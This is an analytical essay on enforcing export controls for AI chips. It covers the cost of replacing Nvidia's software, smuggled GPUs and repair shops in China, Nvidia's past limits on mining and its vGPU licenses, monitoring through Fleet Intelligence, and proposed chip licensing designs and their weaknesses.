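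An AI could perhaps write firmware that behaves exactly like Nvidia's but without a location check. To sign that firmware, however, the operator would have to steal Nvidia's private key or make a mathematical discovery that breaks the signature scheme. The cost estimates below therefore apply only to software above the firmware, and would be irrelevant if the firmware enforced the rule.

### The cost per chip

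If 100 engineers, each costing $500,000 a year, needed two years to write a replacement for all the closed-source software above the firmware, the project would cost $100 million. The team size is a guess, because nobody has published a serious estimate for such a project. The cost per chip would be $100,000 if spread over 1,000 chips, more than three times the price of a $30,000 chip, but $1,000 if spread over 100,000 chips.

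The operator also has to keep the software working as models and operating systems change. Twenty engineers for the next three years would cost another $30 million. If the replacement is 20 percent slower than Nvidia's software, the operator loses another $6,000 of value on every $30,000 chip. On 10,000 chips that comes to $60 million. (Buying a quarter more chips to make up for the lost speed would cost $75 million.)

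For a fleet of $N$ chips, the total cost per chip in dollars is then

$$c(N) = \frac{130{,}000{,}000}{N} + 6{,}000$$

If AI cuts labor costs tenfold, after including the price of the AI, the first number falls to 13 million and the second stays the same.

| Fleet size | Cost per chip with human programmers | Share of chip's price | Cost per chip if AI cuts labor tenfold | Share of chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
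| 1,000 | $136,000 | 453% | $19,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | $19,000 | 63% | $7,300 | 24% |
| 100,000 | $7,300 | 24% | $6,130 | 20% |

AI greatly reduces the cost of a replacement for an owner of 1,000 chips, but barely changes it for an owner of 100,000, whose main cost was already the lost speed. With human programmers, the lost speed costs more than the labor once the fleet exceeds about 22,000 chips. With AI, that threshold falls to about 2,200.

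AI might also recover some of the lost speed by tuning the GPU programs, but vendors can use it for the same purpose. *GEAK V3* describes an AI agent that AMD built to speed up GPU programs in three programming languages. If Nvidia's routines improve as quickly as the operator's, the operator's will still be slower.

The table also leaves out the cost of waiting. If the chips are unusable until the replacement is ready, each one loses $7,500 of value a year over a four-year life. A two-year project would waste $15,000 per chip, half its price, regardless of fleet size. If AI shortened the project to three months, the waste would fall to about $1,900. An operator with 100,000 idle chips would then save $1.3 billion, far more than it would save in salaries. Testing on real hardware may be hard to speed up that much, though, and an operator who can use an old version of CUDA in the meantime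 doesn't have to wait.

### The cost of keeping old software

An operator who has a working copy of CUDA can also keep it for good, and pay in speed. If Nvidia's updates would have made the same chips faster by a fraction $g$ each year, the share of output the operator loses over four years is

$$1 - \frac{4}{1 + (1+g) + (1+g)^2 + (1+g)^3}$$

The formula assumes that the copy is up to date in the first year and never improves after that.

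| Yearly speed gain missed | Output lost over four years | Value lost per $30,000 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | $2,200 |
| 10% | 14% | $4,100 |
| 15% | 20% | $6,000 |
| 20% | 25% | $7,600 |

The AI-written replacement in the earlier table cost $7,300 per chip for a fleet of 10,000 chips. At that price, keeping the old copy would be cheaper unless updates made the chips more than about 19 percent faster every year.

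Good measurements of yearly gains on unchanged chips would settle this, but the available figures cover narrower changes. PyTorch's tests of one new Nvidia tool found a gain of at most 6.5 percent in running a whole model. Gains can come much faster when a model is new and nobody has tuned the software for it. AMD says that it and Nvidia overtook each other in serving the language model MiniMax-M3 during the month after its release. Within days, AMD added support for a 4-bit number format on its existing MI355X chips, and faster programs for attention and other parts of the model.

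The operator might still get some of those gains. In July 2026 AMD ran three language models on two similar servers, one with version 7.0 of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, and the other with a newer preview. The changes AMD lists in the preview include better GPU programs, better scheduling and a better division of work among the chips. An operator, or an AI working for one, can make all three kinds of improvement with a saved compiler and driver.

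New kinds of model are a bigger problem for old software than slowness is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. The smaller one, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, three types of attention and an unusual way of connecting its layers. AMD says each of these choices breaks an assumption in the standard version of Megatron-LM, a widely used library for training large models. AMD had to adapt its training software before its MI355X chip could train the model.

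An operator with old software would have to do similar work, either writing the changes or adapting someone else's new code to an old version of CUDA. AI is good at both, because the training libraries are public and the operator can compare the results with a slower, simpler version of the same model. Fixing a bug in the closed user-mode driver would be much harder.

### Which operators would find it expensive?

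Even if AI made a full replacement ten times cheaper, an operator with 1,000 chips would have to pay 63 percent of the price of the chips for it, and would be better off keeping old software or following the rule. An operator with 10,000 chips also used to have too few to justify a replacement, but AI reduces the cost to about a quarter of the price of the chips. The operator might accept that if the rule would otherwise stop it from using them. For an operator with 100,000 chips, even a replacement written without AI was never very expensive compared with the price of the chips.

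The middle case depends most on the assumed saving. If hardware testing and missing documentation limit the saving to a factor of three, the cost for 10,000 chips is about $10,300 each, or 34 percent of their price. If the replacement were also 40 percent slower than Nvidia's software, instead of 20 percent, the cost would rise to $16,300 per chip, more than half the chip's price. An operator who cannot use the strongest AI models might save less than a factor of three.

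Small operators could also share the work, since a finished driver costs almost nothing to copy. If fifty operators with 1,000 chips each funded one replacement together, their cost per chip would be the same as for a fleet of 50,000, about $8,600 with human programmers or $6,260 with AI. A government could also pay for it, or a large operator could publish its version. The only loss then, even for the owner of a single server, would be the replacement's slower speed.

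## Has withholding software or support stopped anyone so far?

Withholding software or support has probably not stopped anyone in China, where most of the evidence comes from. Nvidia refuses to support chips smuggled into the country, but buyers there pay far above list price for them, and local firms repair them when they break. The buyers have not had to pay for replacement software either, because they can download Nvidia's own. Vendors have had more success restricting cryptocurrency miners and companies that divide one GPU among several users.

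### Smuggled chips in use

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000, though courts have yet to rule on most of those allegations. Many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100, so the central estimate for the number of chips is lower, about 466,000.

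C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found in Chinese procurement records that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), buyers often hide such chips in large orders that cover many products and vendors. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. It thinks these figures almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips named in the available records. The research firm WireScreen found that Tsinghua University, one of China's best, was still awarding contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, presumably because it expected to be able to run them.

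Nvidia has argued since at least July 2025 that buying smuggled chips is a mistake. Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* quotes a spokesperson who called data centers built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically" and said Nvidia provides service and support only for authorized products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, repeated the argument to shareholders in June 2026, saying that advanced data centers are huge integrated systems that depend on trusted hardware, software, networking and continuing support.

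Buyers do not seem to believe this. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026), a server with B300 chips, among Nvidia's most powerful, cost about $1 million in China, nearly double the US list price. If the chips were useless without Nvidia's support, nobody would pay that much for them. (They might pay even more for a server that came with support, so the price does not prove that support is worthless.)

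Some direct evidence also shows that restricted chips are running. Liu's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that in October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Someone had left a tool from DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring software, open without a password, and Lava found the chips through it, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026). DCGM needs Nvidia's driver, so the operator had a working copy. That copy must have been recent, because the B300 came out in 2025, almost three years after the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

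But the 32 chips fill only four servers, at eight chips each, and Lava could not tell where they physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. In November researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models, but Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that the developers may have used data centers outside China. Chips in those data centers could have Nvidia's full support. Neither discovery shows that anyone has trained a leading model on thousands of smuggled chips without Nvidia's help.

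### What the repair trade can fix

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces faulty GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Around a dozen small Chinese firms repair the restricted chips instead, according to a July 2025 Reuters report reprinted by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. One Shenzhen firm had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It was soon repairing up to 500 a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. A second firm could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 percent of a chip's original price.

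These firms test software, repair fans, diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. The larger firm recreates a customer's data center in a room that holds 256 servers to check that a repaired chip works. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repairers who salvage components from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's official versions. Their work is legal in China.

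Repairs are cheap compared with the chips. H100s sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on Chinese black-market sites, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*, so a repair by the larger firm costs 3 to 6 percent of the price of a new chip. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At $2,800 per repair, each chip would cost $560 to $1,400 a year to keep repaired.

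By comparison, a B300 server sells in China for nearly $500,000 more than the US list price, or about $60,000 more for each of its eight chips. The Next Web attributes the high prices to the crackdown on smuggling. Newer chips will probably cost more to repair than H100s, but arresting smugglers still seems to have raised the cost of using smuggled chips far more than refusing to repair them has.

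The repair trade may have trouble keeping up as the chips age. If all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate needed repair every two to five years, there would be 93,000 to 233,000 repairs a year. A dozen firms that each fixed 500 chips a month would manage 72,000 a year. Many of the smuggled chips were nearly new in 2025, so most of those repairs are still to come, and the trade has had time to grow since Reuters described it. Large operators may also have their own technicians. But an operator whose chips fail faster than anyone can fix them will lose capacity, even if its software works.

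Reuters did not report how often repairs succeed, and the firms it interviewed mostly fixed H100s and A100s. Nvidia increasingly sells its newest chips in whole racks with liquid cooling and built-in switches. A shop that can replace an H100's memory may not be able to diagnose why 72 chips in one rack keep losing contact with each other. Huang's argument is more plausible for these racks than for the servers in the Reuters report.

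Buyers of smuggled chips can also get support, though not from Nvidia. In an early Reuters report, repeated by TechPowerUp, a buyer said the seller offered "no warranty or support". But DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* reports that by mid-2025, sellers of smuggled B200s were advertising testing and after-sales support on social media.

### Where these operators get their software

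Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without "approved hardware, software, and technical support" was a nonstarter. But Nvidia posts its drivers and CUDA on its public website, where anyone can download them without proving they own a chip or entering a serial number. The driver package includes the signed firmware. Nvidia's public download servers also carry Fabric Manager, the program that controls the links between chips. PyTorch's standard packages for Nvidia chips include most of the CUDA libraries it needs. The license terms require users to obey export law, but the installation process doesn't check whether they do.

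The repair firms that spoke to Reuters described worn-out hardware and did not mention any chip that was useless because its owner could not get a driver. This is weak evidence by itself, because repair firms see broken chips and an operator with a stalled cluster of smuggled chips has good reason to keep quiet. Still, it is hard to see how an operator could lack software that Nvidia gives away.

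Nvidia would have trouble blocking driver downloads for smuggled chips without also blocking them for legal ones. By Epoch AI's count, it has sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower relative of the H100, to comply with US rules, and both chips use the same driver. If Nvidia stopped Chinese users from downloading it, legal customers would be cut off, and an operator of smuggled H100s could still get a copy from any of them. Those customers also employ engineers who know how to run a cluster of very similar chips.

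Nvidia's support can expose a smuggler. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker, calling himself William, who was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to visit and make sure the equipment was properly installed. A buyer who wants Nvidia's help with a big cluster may therefore have to let Nvidia see where it is. Avoiding such visits may be one reason smugglers' customers are willing to hire a repair shop instead.

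### A customer that Nvidia says it cut off

Nvidia says it also banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, in June 2025 (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS, and US officials have been investigating whether some of it went to China. After the ban, Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records. It also remained an official Nvidia partner.

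It is not clear how strict the ban was. In the same month as those imports, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Megaspeed was able to get new chips five months after Nvidia says it stopped supplying them. Since the ban, the Commerce Department has also allowed Nvidia to send the company parts and replacement components for the kind of repairs that operators of smuggled chips go without. This is weak evidence of how well a customer could survive a real loss of support, but it shows that a vendor may not keep up a refusal for long, even one it has announced.

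### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia used software to restrict what people could do with chips they had legally bought. Cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Games and other programs would run normally. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, without display outputs.

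Nvidia used the RTX 3060's chip and firmware, as well as its driver, to limit cryptocurrency mining. According to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Clarifies That GeForce RTX Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter Goes beyond Drivers*, a company representative described a "secure handshake" between the three. The card accepted only software that Nvidia had signed. Every driver that worked with the card contained the limit, and because the card was new, miners had no earlier driver to go back to.

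Nvidia's limit on mining with the GeForce RTX 3060 worked for less than three weeks after the card went on sale on February 25, 2021. In March, Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver that was missing part of the restriction. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the card accepted the driver because it carried a genuine signature. The driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely even after Nvidia withdrew it. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

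Miners did not care that this driver would never improve. Ethereum mining repeats one fixed calculation, and new driver features are mostly for games, so a miner gains almost nothing from a later driver. Nvidia had no new feature to offer miners that was worth as much as the faulty driver. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted card at about $5 a day. If the limit halved that, the faulty driver was worth about $2.50 a day, or more than $900 a year, on a card with a list price of $329.

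Nvidia then made it harder to use old drivers on new cards. A revised RTX 3060, which shipped from the middle of May 2021, required a driver with an updated limit, according to a release note quoted in HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia restored the limit that spring. Nvidia also extended the limit to new versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* explains that the firmware on those cards rejected any driver older than version 466.71, including all the drivers from before the limit existed. Existing cards of those three models kept their full speed, and Nvidia labeled the new ones "Lite Hash Rate", according to NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

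The second version lasted much longer than the first. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed in 2021 and nearly all of it, on most of the restricted cards, in May 2022, after the limit had held at least partly for about a year. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later, so the restriction had covered most of the period when it mattered. A limit that miners eventually beat can still be useful if the rule only has to last about a year.

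The minimum driver version may be the most useful part of this history for AI chips. Rollback protection lets a chip reject old firmware, and the mining limit shows that firmware can also reject old drivers. A vendor could therefore sell a new AI chip that works only with drivers containing a location check. But it would have to avoid ever signing a driver without the check, and Nvidia mistakenly signed a driver without the mining limit within three weeks.

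Withholding updates would probably put more pressure on AI developers than it did on miners, because developers' models keep changing. But an operator who uses a chip only for one task that rarely changes, such as serving a finished model to users, is in nearly the same position as a miner.

### Virtual GPUs

Nvidia already sells software that stops working properly when its license expires. The software, called virtual GPU or vGPU, divides one physical chip among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the same server. A company might use it to share one expensive GPU among 16 designers. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server, typically for a day at a time, and renews it automatically. The customer can run the license server in its own building or use one that Nvidia hosts.

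If the license server fails, a virtual machine keeps working normally until its current license expires. After about 20 minutes without a license, the software limits the display to 15 frames per second. After a day, it lowers the limit to 3, which makes design work practically impossible. It also slows or disables CUDA programs, depending on the version. The machine returns to full speed when it obtains a license again, and neither the data nor the physical chip is harmed.

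This software's license expires, so a saved copy is of little use on its own, and a customer that stops paying will notice within days. Hobbyists have found ways around the license requirement, but a company with customers and auditors has good reasons to pay.

A training cluster doesn't need Nvidia's vGPU software, because its operator normally gives each whole chip to a single job, which Nvidia's ordinary driver supports without a license. An expired vGPU license also restricts less than an expired usage license built into the chip would, since the operator can shut down the virtual machines and use the same GPU directly. Businesses have accepted expiring software from Nvidia, at least for an optional feature, but that doesn't show they would buy a $30,000 chip that stops working when its license expires.

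### Intel and Nvidia in Russia

Intel and Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. Intel suspended the rest of its business there in April, and Nvidia announced in October that it was closing its Russian office. Russian customers could no longer buy new chips from official sellers or count on the companies' local staff for help.

Intel also blocked Russian visitors from its driver downloads for part of 2022. It restored access around the end of the year and described driver updates as part of its warranty obligations. This is an awkward precedent for withholding updates, because Intel apparently thought it still owed updates to people who had bought its products before the war.

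The block was mostly an inconvenience. Drivers that Russian users had already installed kept working, and the same files remained publicly available in other countries. A Russian company that relied on vGPU subscriptions was presumably worse off, since it could not renew them through official sellers and the software would slow down when they expired.

It is hard to measure how much computing Russia lost because of withheld software, since Russia lost its official supply of chips at the same time. Gamers Nexus notes that Nvidia's products still reach Russia, although Nvidia says it does not sell GPUs there. An operator who bought one of those chips could use the same public drivers as everyone else.

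### The GeForce license

Nvidia also restricts its software by contract. In late 2017 it changed the license for its GeForce drivers to forbid their use in data centers, except for cryptocurrency. Some companies had been filling servers with GeForce cards, which are consumer products, because they cost far less than data-center chips. Nvidia said it did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards for small or noncommercial projects.

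The driver does not enforce this clause. A GeForce card runs at the same speed in a server rack as under a desk, so Nvidia has to discover a violation and then either persuade the user to stop or go to court. Nvidia can realistically do this with a large cloud company in the United States, Europe or Japan. Such a company advertises the hardware it rents out, has assets that a court can seize, and wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. Even if Nvidia never sues, the company could lose its place in line for those chips, which would cost it much more than it saved by using consumer cards.

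The clause has much less force in China. Tsinghua's contracts included the RTX 5090, a GeForce card, along with the A100 and H100. Tsinghua may not have put the GeForce cards in a data center, but if it did, Nvidia would have to find out and then win a case in a Chinese court over chips that US policy is meant to keep out of China. A smuggler's customer, who is already evading US export law, is unlikely to worry about a software license. The same problem applies to other Nvidia license terms, such as the ban on using parts of CUDA to build translation software for rival chips.

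American law works better against the companies that supply Chinese buyers. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million after admitting that its employees had transferred sensitive chip-design technology to a Chinese university (Fortune, 2026). In chip-smuggling cases, prosecutors have also gone after suppliers and middlemen, who were within reach of US courts, unlike most of the people who run the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) lists one case over $160 million in H100s and H200s that people exported or tried to export, and another over $510 million in servers.

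### Which kinds of leverage worked?

The table sorts the cases by what the vendor used as leverage. The third column includes some judgment, particularly for Russia.

| Form of leverage | Case | Whom it restricted | Who could carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that expires | vGPU licenses | Businesses that share GPUs among virtual machines | Anyone who uses the whole chip directly |
| A chip that refuses old drivers | Revised mining limit, from May 2021 | Miners who bought new cards, for about a year | Owners of earlier cards |
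| A limit enforced by driver, chip and firmware together | First mining limit, from February 2021 | Miners with an RTX 3060, and after March mainly those on Linux | Many Windows miners, once Nvidia had signed a driver without the full limit |
| No new downloads | Intel in Russia, 2022 | Users who needed a new driver | Users with a working copy |
| No repairs, parts or advice | Smuggled chips in China | Operators who cannot find a repair shop, and perhaps those with the newest racks | Most operators of H100s and A100s, as far as anyone has reported |
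| A contract | GeForce data-center clause | Cloud companies that Nvidia could sue or stop supplying | Users beyond the reach of US courts who buy through middlemen |

The two most effective restrictions, vGPU licenses and the revised mining limit, were part of the product when customers bought it, so Nvidia did not have to find them or persuade them to install an update. Nvidia has used neither method on the data-center chips that smugglers sell. The market for smuggled chips in China therefore shows only that operators can manage without Nvidia's support while its software remains free to download. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, does not affect operators who never sign up for it.

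## How could dependence on software be made into an enforceable condition?

Nvidia lets anyone download its drivers, so an operator can depend on them completely without having to follow any rule. That dependence can be used to enforce a rule only if someone attaches a condition to the software. Nvidia has started to do this by requiring some cloud companies to run its monitoring software. It could go further and give updates only to chips whose location has been verified. The strictest designs would stop a chip whenever a regulator declined to renew the chip's permission to run, but nobody sells an AI chip that works this way, and the bill now before Congress would probably not require one.

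### Monitoring as a condition of doing business

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software that customers could install to monitor their chips' health. By early November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with the service to become Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

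The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on every server. The agent gathers data on the host computer, the GPUs, the fast links between them and the network, including temperature, power use, memory errors and how busy each chip is. It sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view the whole fleet, set up alerts and download reports. The service is free, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects.

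On newer chips, the agent also checks identity. The chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the measurements, and the agent passes them to Nvidia's attestation service. Nvidia recorded the correct values when it built the firmware, so the service can compare the measurements with those values and return a pass or fail. The check runs daily, or whenever the operator asks. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, so for an H100 or any other Hopper chip, an auditor would have to trust what a program on the operator's own server reported.

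Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify the location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. In its technical introduction, Nvidia explains the identity check in some detail but does not explain how the service establishes a location. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones" by the site where the operator enrolled them. An audit that relied on that entry alone would be about as reliable as the operator's own claim about where the chips are.

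The agent can only read data, so it cannot change a chip's settings, slow the chip down or stop it. Nvidia has long opposed kill switches, and cloud companies presumably find a read-only agent easier to accept, since someone who broke into Nvidia's service could not use the agent to shut down their servers. But because the agent is read-only, the chips run just as well if a provider removes it, and Nvidia would notice only that the chips had stopped reporting.

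A chip that stops reporting is a useful lead, but chips also stop reporting when they break. If each GPU needs repair every two to five years, as industry sources told Reuters, between 55 and 137 chips a day would break in a fleet of 100,000, and an investigator would have to distinguish stolen chips from broken ones. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there, and a provider cannot avoid those checks by uninstalling a program.

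Nvidia named no penalty for refusing when it set out the new requirement. In Southeast Asia, a provider that refuses loses the chance to become an official partner. That could matter a lot to a company that wants each new generation of chips early and whose customers look for Nvidia's endorsement, but it would matter very little to one set up to resell chips in China. A B300 server sells there for nearly $500,000 more than the US list price, so a provider that diverted 100 of them could split nearly $50 million with its middlemen and close down. Nvidia also has to carry out its threats, and Megaspeed was still an official partner after Nvidia said it had banned sales to the company.

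Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs at the time of the November announcement, and Nvidia says the number is growing. A requirement for cloud providers might keep some future chips from reaching China, but it would not cover the roughly 466,000 smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates were already there, because their operators are not applying to be Nvidia's partners.

### Updates only for chips that prove where they are

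A vendor could instead make new software conditional on a location check. Before releasing an update to a chip, Nvidia's server would request a signed attestation from it, time its reply to a ping, and compare the results with a record of where the chip should be. A chip that failed the check would keep running on its existing software, but it would get no new driver or firmware, and Nvidia could refuse to repair it under warranty.

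Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for this. The closest is Petrie's suggestion, in a 2024 paper, that owners who refuse an update could lose their warranty or their favorable treatment in export licensing. That would make other benefits depend on installing updates, rather than making access to updates depend on following the rules. Owners would use attestation to show that they had installed the update.

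Petrie's version has an advantage because an operator can easily copy a driver but cannot copy somebody else's warranty or export approval. If Nvidia gave a new release only to customers whose chips passed the check, any one of them could share it with everyone else who had the same model. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to end public downloads for its data-center chips and tie each copy to a single chip. It could perhaps do that with firmware, which runs inside the chip, by encrypting each copy so that only one chip could decrypt it. This would be much harder with CUDA and the kernel driver, which run on the operator's own computer.

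An operator can escape the condition by never updating, and the resulting loss looks bearable. If updates would have made the chips 5 to 20 percent faster each year, the operator loses 7 to 25 percent of the output that updated chips would have produced over four years. A buyer in China pays about $125,000 for each B300 in a server, so the loss would be worth roughly $9,000 to $31,000 per chip. Someone who has already paid about $60,000 extra for each smuggled chip would probably also put up with old software.

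Refusing warranty repairs would not affect this buyer, who never had a warranty, but it would matter more to a legitimate cloud company with thousands of chips to maintain. Such a company would also need new drivers when it bought the next generation of chips, so it could not avoid the check for long. Much like the Fleet Intelligence requirement, conditional updates would therefore work best on operators who want to stay on good terms with the vendor.

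If Nvidia withheld security fixes from chips that failed the check, it would leave known vulnerabilities open on machines whose users might have done nothing wrong. Exempting the fixes would avoid this, but operators would lose one of the main reasons to cooperate. Nvidia might also owe the fixes to existing customers, as Intel apparently decided it did in Russia.

### A license that runs out

Petrie's main proposal, which he calls Offline Licensing, goes further and uses new firmware to add usage licenses to a chip. The chip makes four checks before accepting a license from a regulator:

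| Part of the license | What the chip checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | It matches the chip's own | Using one license on thousands of chips |
| License number | It is higher than any number the chip has used | Using a license twice |
| Allowance in clock cycles | It is a reasonable amount, for example not negative | Corrupting the meter with a nonsensical value |
| Regulator's signature | It is valid | Forging a license |

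The firmware contains the regulator's public key, which it uses to check for the regulator's signature before letting a chip run. An operator could not get around this rule by replacing the key, because Nvidia's signature would no longer match the changed firmware and the chip would reject it.

Once the chip accepts a license, it permanently records the number as used and adds the license's allowance $a$ to a meter $m$:

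$$m \leftarrow m + a$$

The meter then falls by one with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another license. Petrie's sample license allows $10^{15}$ cycles. At about 1.8 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an H100, that lasts

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 556{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 6.4 \text{ days}$$

A regulator that stopped issuing licenses could halt a cluster within a week, even if the cluster had no internet connection. But an operator who had saved ten licenses for each chip could keep going for another two months. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more.

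Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time closely, which makes rules based on them simple to write. A cycle count doesn't show what the chip is calculating, but Petrie only wanted to turn chips on or off. He therefore thinks the firmware would probably be simpler to write than Nvidia's 2021 mining limit, which had to distinguish Ethereum mining from games. He roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version.

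The chip also needs somewhere safe to record which licenses it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an outsider can usually rewrite it. Petrie prefers the one-way fuses that chips already use for rollback protection, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. With 100 fuses, one for each license, a chip that has to last five years needs licenses that last at least 18 days each. Any unused part of a license is also lost when the chip loses power, so a chip that lost power once a week would run out of fuses in less than two years.

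Petrie's alternative does not use the fuses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. An old reply cannot be reused because the random data changes each time. However, every restart has to wait for a reply, which could be a nuisance in a large cluster where some machine is always restarting.

Petrie argues that the vendor should not decide who gets a license, because it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Nvidia could still deliver the licenses from its existing servers. The owner of a cluster with no outside connection could send its chips' identity numbers to the regulator by email and load the replies by hand.

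### Weaknesses in the firmware design

Every firmware release has to enforce the license requirement. If Nvidia repeated the mistake it made with its mining limit and signed a release that didn't check for a license, every chip whose version counter still accepted that release could run without one.

The regulator's private key is also a tempting target, because a thief could use it to issue unlimited licenses. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two out of three, so that stealing one key would not be enough, but this does not help if someone steals Nvidia's own key.

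Physical tampering is harder to rule out. An operator might interfere with the meter, keep the chip from reading it, or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie's defenses include comparing several clocks, canceling the remaining allowance if their readings differ, and tying the checks to operations the chip performs constantly. How well these would work depends on details of the chip that Nvidia doesn't publish. Petrie infers from a product brief that the H100 has the basic security features the design needs, but he could not tell whether it has enough spare secure memory.

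Unannounced inspections could look for signs of tampering, and rewards for researchers who report flaws could help Nvidia fix them. But an operator in a country that keeps inspectors out would have plenty of time to experiment, and a single success might teach it a method that works on all its chips.

### Why the condition has to be there from the start

A smuggler can keep a chip offline and shield it from radio signals, and Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to such a chip. A license solves this problem because the chip stops when it receives no renewal, so cutting the connection only makes it stop sooner.

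An ordinary H100, by contrast, runs indefinitely without a license. Its owner can refuse firmware that adds a license requirement, just like any other update, and the owner of a smuggled chip surely would. These designs therefore can't do much about the chips already in China, which will remain usable until they wear out or become obsolete.

Vendors would have to build the condition into new chips before shipping them, as happened with the revised mining limit on new graphics cards. They have little reason to do this voluntarily, since a chip that can stop working is less attractive to buyers. Petrie suggested that the government could give them an incentive by letting them sell licensed chips to customers that export controls would otherwise exclude. Those customers might accept the restriction if they could not get the chips otherwise.

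### Checks built into the circuits

Firmware licensing depends on a few parts of the chip, so an attacker who defeats those parts can bypass it. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the license check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as part of an addition or the routing of data. It starts with an allowance of zero, generates its own random number, and stays locked until it receives a license matching that number. If too many blocks remain locked, the chip produces faulty results.

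Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks hold only public keys, which the manufacturer builds permanently into the circuit, so an attacker has no secret to extract. A physical attack would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie also suggests using several types of cryptography, so that breaking one would not unlock the whole chip.

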